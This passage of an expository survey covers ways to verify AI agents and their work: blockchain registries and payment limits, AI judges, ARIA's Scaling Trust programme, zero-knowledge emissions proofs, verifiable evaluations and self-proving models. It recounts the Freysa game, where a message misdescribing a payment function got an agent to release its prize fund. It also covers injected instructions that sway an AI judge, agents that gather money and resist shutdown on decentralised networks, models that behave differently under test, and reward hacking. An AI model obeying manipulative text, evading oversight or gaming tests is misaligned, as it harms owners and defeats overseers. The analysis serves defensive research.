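2. The **reputation registry** lets clients post scores after a job, with labels and a link to more detailed comments.
3. The **validation registry** lets the agent's owner ask a particular validator to check a piece of work. The request contains a hash of the material, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. It might rerun the job, check a zero-knowledge proof or examine an attestation.

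*How Ethereum Could Become The Default Network For AI Development, Vitalik Explains* reports that 13,000 agents registered in one day. Registering is easy, so this count is a poor measure of how many agents do useful work.

The identity registry can show that a file belongs to a certain agent, but not that its contents are true. The owner can also sell the token, and the buyer could run a much worse model under the same number and keep the good reviews. Fake reviews are easy to produce because anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like. The owner could use 50 of them to give the agent 50 top scores. The standard lets clients choose which reviewers to count, but this works only if they already know some honest reviewers.

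Validation offers the best evidence of the three, especially when the validator publishes a proof that the client can check. But the registry simply stores the score, so a validator that gives everyone 100 looks the same on the ledger as one that sees only excellent work.

ERC-8004 leaves payment to other systems, such as x402, which lets a website charge an agent for each request. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* points out that nothing in x402 connects the payment to the work, so a provider can take the money and send back nothing. Pagnia and Gärtner had already shown in 1999 that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party.

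A smart contract can be that third party when a proof can show that the work was done, but there is no such proof that a translation is good.

### An AI as the judge

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose having another AI judge an agent's work. They consider it plausible that general AI will first emerge from many specialised agents that trade their skills, rather than from one very capable model, so they would regulate the market in which the agents trade. Contracts between agents would state the price and the limits of the task, such as how much computing the agent may use, which data it must not touch and which principles it must follow. If the agent broke the terms, the contract would withhold payment and alert the overseers.

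A contract can't check by itself whether an agent has followed a principle or translated a text accurately, just as it can't check compliance with Carlson's ban on fraud. An AI judge would therefore act as the contract's oracle for such terms. It would read the finished work and the constraints and return "pass" or "fail", and the contract would act on that verdict. Agents would also post a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks, and would forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. As with other stakes, the bond's required size depends mostly on the chance of detection.

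Suppose the contract for the manual holds $200 and the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad translations. That may be acceptable for a single attempt. But if the contract lets the agent resubmit without limit and the judge's errors are independent, a bad translation has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of passing within 20 attempts. The contract can cap the number of attempts, which is easy to enforce.

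Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. The judge has to read text written by the agent it is judging, and that text could contain instructions that cause the judge to approve it. Tomašev and colleagues describe similar traps in web pages and databases, where an agent mistakes an attacker's text for trustworthy information. In a footnote, they say that judges need robust protection against manipulation, should come from independent bodies and should undergo strict performance tests. The problem deserves more than a footnote, because the contract will release or withhold the money according to the judge's verdict on the translation, even if that verdict is wrong.

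FlashProve could add evidence that the agreed model had produced the verdict, but the proof would still be valid if the translation had manipulated the judge. A panel of judges would be harder to manipulate only if its members had different weaknesses, which copies of one model do not.

Proposals differ on what happens to a forfeited bond. Tomašev and colleagues would pay it into an insurance pool or to the harmed party, which is fair to real victims but gives dishonest clients a reason to make false complaints. Crapis and Buterin avoid this by destroying the money, but then victims get nothing.

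### Talking an agent out of its money

In November 2024, a public game tested whether people could persuade Freysa, an agent run by a language model, to release a prize fund in ether. The agent controlled the fund and had instructions never to pay it out. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and most of the fees went into the fund. After 481 attempts failed, the 482nd succeeded by misrepresenting what the agent's payment function did. The agent transferred the entire fund, 13.19 ether or about $47,000, to the sender.

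The organisers invited these attacks, and players could learn from earlier attempts, so the game doesn't show how often a current agent would fail in ordinary use. Still, 481 refusals did not guarantee that the agent would refuse the next attempt. A bank might have stopped or reversed such a payment, but on a blockchain it was final.

The owner of an agent can limit the damage by keeping the money in a contract and giving the agent a key that can only request payments. Suppose the contract pays at most $100 a day, and only to addresses on a list $L$ that the owner has approved. If the agent has already spent $s$ dollars that day and asks to pay $p$ dollars to address $A$, the contract pays only if

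$$A \in L \quad \text{and} \quad s + p \le 100.$$

The contract does not take the agent's conversations as input, so a message that persuades the agent cannot raise the limit. If Freysa's fund had been under this rule, the winner would have received at most $100 a day, and only at an address on the list.

The contract limits the loss from a manipulated agent but doesn't improve the agent's judgement. The agent could still waste $100 every day, or $36,500 a year, at approved addresses, for instance by renting computers that nobody needs. The actual loss depends on how soon someone notices, and an owner who checks the account every three days would lose about $300. The owner can also limit the loss by depositing less. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, considers this kind of access control the real value of Ethereum for agents, and gives the example of an agent whose wallet holds only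 $50.

Even a rule this simple has details that matter:

- If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can spend $100 just before and another $100 just after.
- If the wallet holds ether instead of a dollar token, the contract needs an oracle for the exchange rate, and a false rate would change the limit.
- If the list includes an exchange, an attacker could persuade the agent to buy a worthless token there, and the money would end up outside the list.
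- If the agent can get hold of the key that changes the rules, the limit is worthless. The owner should keep that key on another device. A delay on every change, like the one that made a rescue possible after the DAO attack, would leave time to cancel it.

A low limit also makes the agent less useful. It couldn't buy a $400 plane ticket without asking the owner to approve an exception, and a manipulated agent might give the owner a convincing reason to say yes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system could manipulate the people who review its actions, or send them more requests than they can examine. A payment limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as an agent emailing the owner's private files to a stranger.

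### Agents that are hard to stop

The spending limit is reliable because the contract enforces it without exceptions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that this reliability becomes dangerous when the agent writes the contract.

Banks can freeze accounts and have to know who their customers are. Marino and Juels name four properties that make blockchains different. No bank or government controls the payments, nobody can change a contract after its release, people trade under addresses instead of names, and strangers can do business without trusting each other. In the hands of AI agents, they argue, these properties create three new routes to harm:

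| Route | What makes it possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody can halt a payment or delete a contract | An agent told to increase its funds starts a pyramid scheme, and the authorities can't shut it down |
| Anonymity | Addresses don't reveal who is behind them, and services called mixers hide where money came from | Investigators find the harmful payments but not the agent's owner |
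| Automaticity | Contracts run without anyone's help | A fraudulent contract keeps taking victims' money after its creator has gone |

Even without a malicious owner, an agent with a badly specified task may acquire money as a shortcut, because money helps with nearly any goal. The evaluation organisation METR tests whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet as part of assessing whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Someone gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a new token, $GOAT, and the agent promoted the token until its holdings were worth more than $1 million.

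Developers can also put the agent itself on a decentralised network. The companies ElizaOS and Oasis offer to run agents on many machines with trusted execution environments. These environments would shield any agent, including a harmful one, from the machines' owners. If one owner switched off their machine, others could keep the agent running.

The issuers of the main dollar tokens can freeze them and have often done so at the request of the police, so Marino and Juels go too far when they write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. Many contracts were also built with a pause button or a way for their developers to replace the code. The argument is stronger for an agent that holds ether and writes its own contracts.

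Even such an agent usually has to convert its cryptocurrency to ordinary money at some point, and the exchanges that do this are the best place to intervene. Marino and Juels also list ways around this, such as using exchanges in countries with few rules, paying directly with dollar-pegged tokens, or sending the money through a mixer first.

They call for research on four kinds of guardrail: pre-release tests of how well a model can use a blockchain, safeguards in agents before they get access, kill switches for smart contracts, and fraud detection that also looks for harmful agents. Tests and fraud detection look the most promising because they don't need the agent's cooperation. A kill switch would help with contracts written by careful developers, but a harmful agent could leave it out of its own contracts. It also gives somebody the power to stop an honest contract, a kind of power that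 blockchains are meant to remove.

The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would address some of these problems. Every agent would need an identity tied to a verified legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when something looked wrong. But that market would be separate from the open internet and ordinary finance, and an agent that failed the identity check could still trade on public Ethereum, which has no such check. The proposal also conflicts with zkAPI, which is meant to prevent providers from knowing who is paying. A compromise might let customers prove in zero knowledge that they had passed an identity check, and allow their names to be revealed after serious harm. Somebody would have to control the procedure for revealing them.

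Buterin does not want agents to run without people. In February 2026, he told a developer who had presented an autonomous agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. But his own programme makes such agents easier to build, because a standard for hiring and paying agents works whether or not a person is watching them.

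### What the survey recommends

Juels also co-edited *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field. The survey concludes that the two technologies are still "in the very early stages of meaningful integration". Its main security recommendation is to protect the whole system around a model. AI developers mostly try to make the model refuse harmful requests, but according to the survey, this will become inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. Verified execution and authenticated data could provide assurances that the model can't. The $100 limit is a simple example, because it holds even if the model is fooled.

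Decentralising an agent by running it on a thousand computers makes it harder for any one operator to tamper with its program, but doesn't change the agent's decisions. If a message can trick it into emptying its wallet, all the computers will confirm the transfer. A spending limit would work just as well on a bank's server, as long as the customer trusts the bank.

For this reason, Allen and colleagues ask supporters of blockchain payments to show what agents gain from them. Possible advantages include low fees and accounts that don't need a human owner, though the lack of an owner is also what worries Marino and Juels. Most projects so far have shown only that such payments are feasible, and Allen and colleagues want measured comparisons with centralised services. They also want researchers to work out which dangers, such as unstoppable agents and rogue contracts, are realistic and which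 countermeasures would work.

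## Agents that prove claims to each other: ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

A spending limit caps what an agent can lose, but doesn't help it decide whom to buy from. A registry like ERC-8004 can identify a supplier's agent without showing that the agent's claims about the supplier's factory are true. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, is running a programme called Scaling Trust on how agents can prove such claims to each other.

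According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), people spend a lot of time and money finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. AI agents could reduce this enough to make tiny deals worthwhile. For example, a delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents two pence for the pollution the van causes on their street. But agents would often deal with strangers who have reasons to lie. ARIA wants agents to be able to check each other's claims directly, because otherwise they would probably all go through a few large platforms that see everything and set the rules.

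The programme relies on programmable cryptography and trusted hardware. Programmable cryptography covers methods that compute on private data or prove something about it, including zero-knowledge proofs, whereas ordinary encryption only protects data in storage or in transit. Trusted hardware can attest to the program it is running. ARIA considers hardware practical today but less secure, so it suggests using hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for more valuable deals if the computation is small or the parties can accept the overhead.

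One proposed use is "verifiable forgetting", in which a lender reads a customer's financial history and then proves that it has deleted the data. This could work if the history never leaves the protected hardware, but no proof can show that an employee who saw it on a screen didn't write it down.

ARIA mostly leaves it to others to make agents capable and faithful to their owners, and expects to make progress on coordination even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is reasonable for checking a stranger's claims, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who sends it. But an agent that serves its owner badly can check every proof correctly and still accept a terrible deal.

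### Money, milestones and tests

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives the budget as £49.8 million and describes three tracks:

| Track | What it pays for | How ARIA will judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Competitions between agents, with an initial prize pool of £8 million | Whether agents complete their tasks without breaking their security rules |
| Tooling | Open-source agents and components | Results in the Arena, range of tasks, running costs and number of outside users |
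| Fundamental research | Theory and new ways to secure physical processes | Milestones agreed with each team |

The Arena needs both scores because an agent could avoid leaking secrets by refusing to talk, or might close many deals by revealing everything. Some teams will enter only to make other agents break their rules. ARIA plans a physical space in the UK where agents run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. There is £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season. Winners must publish their agents to collect the money.

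The plan was to open the Arena by the end of 2026, run one trial season and then four quarterly ones, and prepare the tools for wider use. In mid-2027 ARIA will decide which projects deserve more support. By the end of the programme, it wants to have demonstrated the tools in the real world, gathered evidence that people can trust them, and seen companies start using them. At least some of the tools should enable deals that people or ordinary software could not have made.

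ARIA also wants agents to choose or invent security protocols for each deal. The first version of the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (November 2025), defines four levels of skill, from an assistant that advises a human (Level 1) to a researcher that discovers new cryptography and new kinds of vulnerability (Level 4). It put AI at Level 1. That estimate is out of date, because Claude has since helped build FlashProve and AI has helped find an attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

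### From a factory's records to one proof

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is one of the funded projects, with a £2.4 million ARIA grant. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, leads it with Martin Pompéry of the non-profit SINE Foundation. Kleppmann (2026) introduced the centre on 7 October in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, and the centre posted an announcement on its own website on 9 November.

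CCTI's website *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent says the supplier has low emissions and sound finances, but the records that would show this are confidential.

Suppose the supplier makes steel brackets. The buyer wants the electricity for each bracket to cause at most 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, and wants the supplier to have enough cash for three months' bills. The evidence might travel as follows:

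1. The factory's meter counts 120,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, and the bank records the supplier's balance and payments. **A false meter reading would enter here**, before any cryptography has begun.
2. A chip in the meter signs the reading. The supplier downloads its bank records in a way that lets it prove they came from the bank. The electricity company signs a figure for the emissions per kilowatt-hour, here 0.1 kg.
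3. The supplier's software matches each payment to a digital invoice. Invoices can carry emissions data, backed by proofs from the companies that sold the materials.
4. The software produces a zero-knowledge proof that all the signatures are valid and that the records meet both standards. With 40,000 brackets, emissions are 120,000 × 0.1 ÷ 40,000 = 0.3 kg each.
5. The buyer's agent checks the proof. It learns that the supplier meets the standards, but not its balance, its electricity use or the names of its customers.

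TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, lets the supplier check that the records in step 2 came from its bank, but doesn't let it prove this to the buyer. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same secret keys, so the supplier could forge a record of the conversation. A tool called TLSNotary splits the supplier's keys with a second party, so that neither can forge the bank's messages alone. If the second party is someone other than the buyer, the buyer has to trust that they haven't colluded with the supplier.

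The meter reading in step 2 follows a design by Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, for data centres that want to tell each customer its share of their emissions. The meter's manufacturer signs the meter's public key, and a certificate authority signs the manufacturer's key after checking that the company is genuine. The data centre then calculates

$$\text{customer's emissions} = I \times X \times C,$$

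where $I$ is the emissions per kilowatt-hour, $X$ the data centre's total electricity use and $C$ the customer's share of it. At 0.2 kg per kilowatt-hour, a customer responsible for 3% of 50,000 kilowatt-hours causes 300 kg of emissions. A zkSNARK shows that the multiplication is right and that $I$ and $X$ carry valid signatures. The customer sees only the 300 kg and the authority's public key.

The share $C$ comes from the data centre's own records, so it needs another check. Man and colleagues suggest proving that all the shares add up to 100%, but the operator could still invent customers and assign half of the emissions to them. A public log in which customers look up their own entries would help catch false entries for real customers, but nobody would check the entries for invented ones. A better test would be to compare the shares with the payments in the company's accounts, since invented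 customers would not have paid anything.

### When the meter is wrong

Suppose the bracket maker has run a cable around its meter and secretly uses another 80,000 kilowatt-hours. Its true emissions are 0.5 kg per bracket, which is over the limit. The proof still gives 0.3 kg and passes, because it uses the 120,000 kilowatt-hours that the meter signed.

Man and colleagues assume that nobody bypasses the meter, and argue that the electricity company has a reason to check because it bills from the same readings. This makes fraud riskier, but it also means that if a supplier did bypass the meter, its payments would match the false reading. Bank records are more useful against a supplier that burns diesel in its own generator, since they would show the fuel purchases.

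That works only if the supplier discloses all its accounts. Kleppmann describes a steelmaker that proves it bought renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke, the fuel used in blast furnaces. It also has to prove that it isn't reselling another company's steel. The claim that it bought no coke covers every payment the company made, so a payment from an undisclosed account could make it false without affecting any of the signatures. Man and colleagues propose proving that payments to suppliers add up to the total in the audited accounts. This requires a human auditor again, but only about once a year, while software could produce proofs far more often.

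Other teams in the programme also work on the link between data and physical things. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists one that is embedding watermarks in the movements of robots and another that is providing data from automated manufacturing. ARIA is also interested in physically unclonable functions, which use tiny accidental differences between chips to identify each one. They could show that a reading came from a particular meter, but not that all the factory's electricity passed through it.

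### The kernel and the context

A verification scheme moves trust from one place to another. Its kernel is the mechanism that people can inspect and test. Its context is everything else they have to believe about the world for the result to mean what they think it means. For the bracket maker, the two divide like this:

| Claim | Kernel | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions are at most 0.4 kg per bracket | The signatures are valid and the arithmetic is right | The meter measures all the electricity, and the number of brackets is true |
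| The supplier can pay three months' bills | The balance came from the bank | The supplier has no hidden debts and didn't borrow the money for a day |
| The brackets come from this factory | The invoices match the payments | Nobody swapped the goods before delivery |

Either the kernel or the context can fail. A fault in the kernel let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The fault in TerraUSD, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar, was in the context. Its code ran as written, but the currency collapsed in 2022 because people lost confidence in the trading scheme that supported its price.

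Better cryptography improves only the kernel. If one proof in $2^{100}$ is forged but one meter in 50 is wrong, the buyer's risk is still about 2%. The buyer would do better paying for a meter inspection than demanding a stronger proof.

CCTI describes its goal as verifying claims "without trusted intermediaries". This is too strong, because the buyer still has to trust intermediaries, namely the bank, the meter's manufacturer and the certificate authority. They are better to rely on than the supplier because they have less to gain from the sale.

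### Why checkable promises allow more deals

Even if its records are accurate, the supplier might send cheap substitutes once it has the order, and the buyer might refuse to pay. The table shows each side's possible gains from a single deal in thousands of pounds, with the supplier's first.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier sends good brackets** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Supplier sends substitutes** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

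Whatever the buyer does, the supplier earns £1,000 more by sending substitutes. The buyer likewise gains £1,000 by not paying. If both follow their own interests, they end up with nothing, although an honest deal would have given them £2,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each side can make a binding promise that the other can check: "I will cooperate if you make the same promise, but not otherwise." If both make it, they get £2,000 each. A side that refuses gets nothing, so neither has a reason to refuse. ARIA calls such promises credible commitments. It lists them, along with the ability to read each other's code, among the advantages that agents could have over people.

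The same idea works in many other games. If programs can read each other's code before they act, almost any outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself can be stable, even if they meet only once. Without such access, such outcomes are usually stable only if the two sides deal repeatedly and can punish each other for past cheating.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it exposes a false promise with probability $q$ and the honest side then withdraws, a cheat earns £3,000 with probability $1-q$ and otherwise nothing. Cheating pays less than the honest £2,000 when

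$$3(1-q) < 2,$$

or when $q$ is above one third. If the substitutes would earn the supplier £100,000, $q$ has to be above 98%.

Agents that can make more kinds of agreements can also make more harmful ones. For example, two suppliers could keep their prices high by making checkable promises, so that each can confirm the other won't undercut it. ARIA lists the risk that agents with cryptographic skills could form cartels against people.

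The buyer can also make a binding promise much more easily than the supplier can. The buyer can lock the payment in a smart contract, but nothing similar can force a factory to make good brackets. The proof of low emissions covers only last month, and the supplier could switch to dirtier electricity tomorrow. The buyer could limit its loss to a month's payment by paying in monthly instalments, each released after a new proof, but it would still learn of a broken promise only afterwards.

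Reading the agents' code wouldn't settle this either, because nobody can reliably predict from a language model's weights whether it will act as agreed.

### Results and hypotheses

Most of the programme had only just started in autumn 2026.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Proof of a data centre's emissions | A 2025 design for one meter reading and one customer, without measured proving times |
| Review of cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data | Kleppmann's preliminary project, completed in early 2026 |
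| Combined proof of a supplier's finances and emissions | Planned |
| Open-source tools | Seven teams at work, including CCTI |
| Fundamental research | Two teams starting |
| Arena | In preparation |

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page lists the preliminary project as finished. Kleppmann says the Cambridge group has since been relaxing the simplifying assumptions in its data-centre design and extending the method to other products, such as crops that must not come from recently deforested land. Handling many meters and customers at once is difficult because a single proof would become too large, so Man and colleagues were looking for ways to split it into smaller ones.

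CCTI's main claim, still a hypothesis, is that proofs will let agents reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not. CCTI plans to test this with prototypes based on language models, and to develop game-theoretic models that help agents decide when another piece of evidence is worth obtaining.

The experiments should include dishonest suppliers, some with forged signatures and others with genuine signatures on false readings. They should measure how many bad deals the agents refuse as well as how many good ones they make, because counting agreements alone would favor an agent that accepts every claim. False readings would be harder to catch than forged signatures, since the suppliers' proofs would be valid.

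## Proofs about behaviour: test scores, reward models and self-proving models

Nobody can reliably predict a language model's behaviour from its weights, so people mostly judge models by testing them. Developers often publish the scores in a document called a model card. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that these scores are self-declared, and that an auditor who relies on the developer's documents may see only a favourable selection. A proof of inference like FlashProve's can show which model produced an answer, but not whether that model's published scores are accurate. Several groups have tried to extend such proofs to cover how well a model behaves.

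### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that proves a secret model's score on a public test:

1. The developer converts the model to a standard file format, and the software turns it into a circuit that a zkSNARK can check.
2. The developer runs the model on every test question in the ordinary way.
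3. For each question, the software proves that a model with weights $W$ gave this answer. The proof contains the hash $H(W)$ but doesn't reveal the weights.
4. The developer publishes all the proofs. Anyone can check them, confirm that they contain the same hash, and work out the score.

Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that an answer they received came from a model with the same hash.

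Publishing every answer lets outsiders calculate other scores too. Suppose a face-recognition model gets 98% of men right and 70% of women, and 80% of the test photos show men. Its overall score of 92% looks good, but outsiders can find the weakness by scoring the two groups separately. However, a rival could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can avoid this with a further proof that reveals only the overall score, but that would also hide the lower score for women.

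The team tried the system on a range of small models:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| LSTM, an older type of text model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

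The language model took far longer than the image generator, despite having fewer weights, because its circuit was almost five times as large. The prover also needed a 219 GB file of public parameters for it.

A language model needs a separate proof for every token. At nanoGPT's speed, proving 1,000 one-word answers to a multiple-choice test would have taken 32 days on one machine. FlashProve could prove 1,000 such answers from Maverick, a model 1.6 million times as large, in about 2.6 hours on one GPU. Proving time is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for short multiple-choice tests. FlashProve's 1,024-token limit is still a serious obstacle for tests in which a model works on a task for hours.

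*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) has since extended the idea to proofs about where training data came from. But faster and broader proofs don't improve the test itself. A developer could run 50 tests and publish only the best result, or train the model on the test questions until it had memorised the answers, and every proof would still be valid. South and colleagues accept that a proved score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". One remedy they suggest is a secret test run by a company or regulator, which would publish only the test's hash. Developers then couldn't train on the questions, and the examiner couldn't quietly change them between models.

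### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

Even an honest test with a perfect score leaves room for many failures. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 3,000 independent questions and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{3{,}000}.$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, this is about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In 10 million uses, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, the evaluator would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Proving the 3,000 results in zero knowledge would rule out that the developer had made them up, but it wouldn't change this calculation.

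The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the test might provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The more serious assumption is that real use resembles the test. By the same arithmetic, the agent's 481 refusals in the Freysa game would have put its failure rate below about 0.6%. But attackers don't pick their messages at random, and the next message succeeded.

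*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a failure that involved no attacker. The researchers trained small language-model components to answer yes-or-no questions by following a chain of statements about people. Each component runs in loops, and the language model reads its answer after a set number of loops. One component needed two loops per statement. It answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when the researchers let it finish. In actual use, the model read the component's answer too early, and its answers were wrong on chains of four or more statements. The component failed a mathematical check because the check, unlike the tests, took the number of loops into account.

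The same kind of check proved that 23 other components never answer "yes" when the right answer is "no", however long the chain. Lean confirmed the proof for nine of them. This is a much stronger result than any test score, and it was possible because the components are small and the right answer has an exact definition. The proofs don't cover how the language model turns text into the component's input, so the researchers still had to measure how well it does that.

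A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, but the software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A hash of the software would have matched in both places. A language model that can tell a test from ordinary use could likewise pass the test with the same weights that later cause harm.

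Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of hidden flaws in a model.

### Proving the scores used in training

Scores also shape a model's behaviour during training. Typically, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually train the reward model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

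*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), short for "verifiable reward-model-as-a-service", describes a service that returns each score with a proof. In one example, a marketplace pays workers to write answers, based on a score from an outside company. That company could save money by using a smaller reward model, or send back an old score instead of calculating a new one.

A proof that covers only the calculation wouldn't prevent this. Suppose the company gives one worker's answer 9 points, with a valid proof, and then returns the same score and proof for another worker's much worse answer. The proof would pass both times. VRMaaS therefore gives each job its own identifier,

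$$H(\text{service}, \text{customer}, H(\text{prompt}), H(\text{answer}), n, \text{policy}),$$

where $n$ is a random number for that job. Each proof is tied to this identifier, the committed weights, the rounding rules, the verifier's version and the order of the calculation steps.

The team built a bare proof system without these ties and tested both it and VRMaaS on two tiny models. The bare system accepted six kinds of substitution that VRMaaS rejected, including another job's identifier and another model's commitment. The comparison slightly overstates VRMaaS's advantage, because designers of other systems can add the same ties, as the team acknowledges. FlashProve, for instance, already ties each proof to a commitment, a prompt and an answer.

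The team then tested VRMaaS on reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights:

| What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to produce a score and its proof on one A100 GPU | 49.8 to 206.1 seconds |
| Time for an auditor to check a proof | 1.94 to 5.11 seconds |
| Pairs of answers that the proved and original versions ranked the same way | 93.5% to 99% |
| Outcome of 13 kinds of tampering, each tried on three models | All rejected |

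In the slowest run, proving that the calculation had used the committed weights took three-quarters of the time. If a training run used a million scores, proving them all at that speed would take one GPU about six and a half years. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend the system for audits and payments, where the proof can arrive later. An auditor of a training run could also ask for proofs of a random sample of the scores.

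VRMaaS proves an integer version of the reward model, as FlashProve does for language models, so the rankings sometimes differ from the original model's. At the lowest agreement rate, 93.5%, the two versions disagreed on 13 of 200 pairs. Most disagreements are probably harmless, since 10 of the 12 for the largest model and the longest texts were close calls. But in one of the other two, the original version scored the first answer 1.6 points above the second, while the proved version scored it 1.2 points below.

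The proof also doesn't cover the first step, in which software converts the text into numbers that the reward model can score. A dishonest company couldn't reuse an old proof for the second worker, but it could make a new one from the first worker's numbers and attach the second worker's identifier. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover the conversion too.

### A correctly computed score can still be wrong

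The team also compared the scores with a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. The proved version gave that answer the higher score in 54.5% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model and the length of the text, compared with 50% for random guessing. When one prompt asked for the most used programming language in 2024, both the proved and the original version favoured the answer that the benchmark had rejected, though the proof of the score would still be valid.

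Training can make such errors worse. If a reward model scores long, confident answers slightly too high, the language model will learn to write them whether or not they are true. An auditor could check the proof of every score and find nothing wrong. Liao and colleagues state that VRMaaS does not certify a reward model as fair, unbiased, aligned or resistant to this kind of exploitation.

Proving that the rewards were right would require an exact definition of a good answer. Developers train reward models on human judgements largely because they don't have such a definition. Provable contracts face the same specification problem with "harm".

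VRMaaS would still be useful to a regulator that had approved a particular reward model and wanted to know whether the developer had used it. But the regulator would also need a proof of the training itself, since a developer could collect proved scores and then train on different ones.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose that a model should prove that its answer is right, instead of proving which weights produced it. The user runs a short program, the verifier $V$, that checks the proof. People write this program by hand and show mathematically that it is sound. For every question $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every possible prover $P$,

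$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ for } x \text{ after questioning } P] \le s,$$

where $s$ is a very small number. A model is "$\beta$-self-proving" if, on questions drawn from a given source, it convinces the verifier with probability at least $\beta$.

Only $\beta$ is an average, so if real questions are harder than the test questions, the model will prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier won't start accepting wrong ones. The limits of test scores therefore don't apply to the answers the verifier accepts. The user also doesn't need to know which model answered, because the verifier's check doesn't assume that any model is trustworthy.

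The paper's example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model gives this answer along with two coefficients, 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

1. Does 53 divide both numbers? Yes, because $212 = 4 \times 53$ and $159 = 3 \times 53$.
2. Do the coefficients produce 53? Yes, because $1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53$.

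Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The first check shows that 53 divides both numbers, so it is their greatest common divisor.

Both checks are necessary. An answer of 51 would fail the first check, because 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. An answer of 1 would pass the first check, since 1 divides everything, but it would fail the second. Both 212 and 159 are multiples of 53, so adding or subtracting multiples of them always gives a multiple of 53, and no coefficients can produce 1. In this example $s$ is exactly zero.

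### How often the model could prove its answer

The team trained small language models, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and coefficients | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
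| Answers, coefficients and worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first model was almost always right but gave the user no way to spot its mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the model tried to write its own proofs, and training strengthened whatever had led to a proof the verifier accepted. This run took over a month on a single GPU.

Training on worked steps was much more efficient, at about 75 minutes per run. The steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders. For example, dividing 212 by 159 leaves 53, and dividing 159 by 53 leaves nothing, so the answer is 53. The models also proved answers that take more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

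At the best model's rates, 1,000 questions would produce 960 correct answers with valid proofs, 26 correct answers without valid proofs, and 14 wrong answers. The verifier would reject the last two groups, so the user would lose 26 correct answers but accept no wrong ones. That is well worth it when mistakes have serious consequences.

A computer can find common divisors without AI, so the experiment only demonstrates the principle. Each skill also needed its own model. That limit has since eased, at least in mathematics, where general-purpose models now write Lean proofs across many areas and Lean checks them. Amit and colleagues note that models which write formal proofs fit their definition of self-proving models.

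### Which answers have a checker

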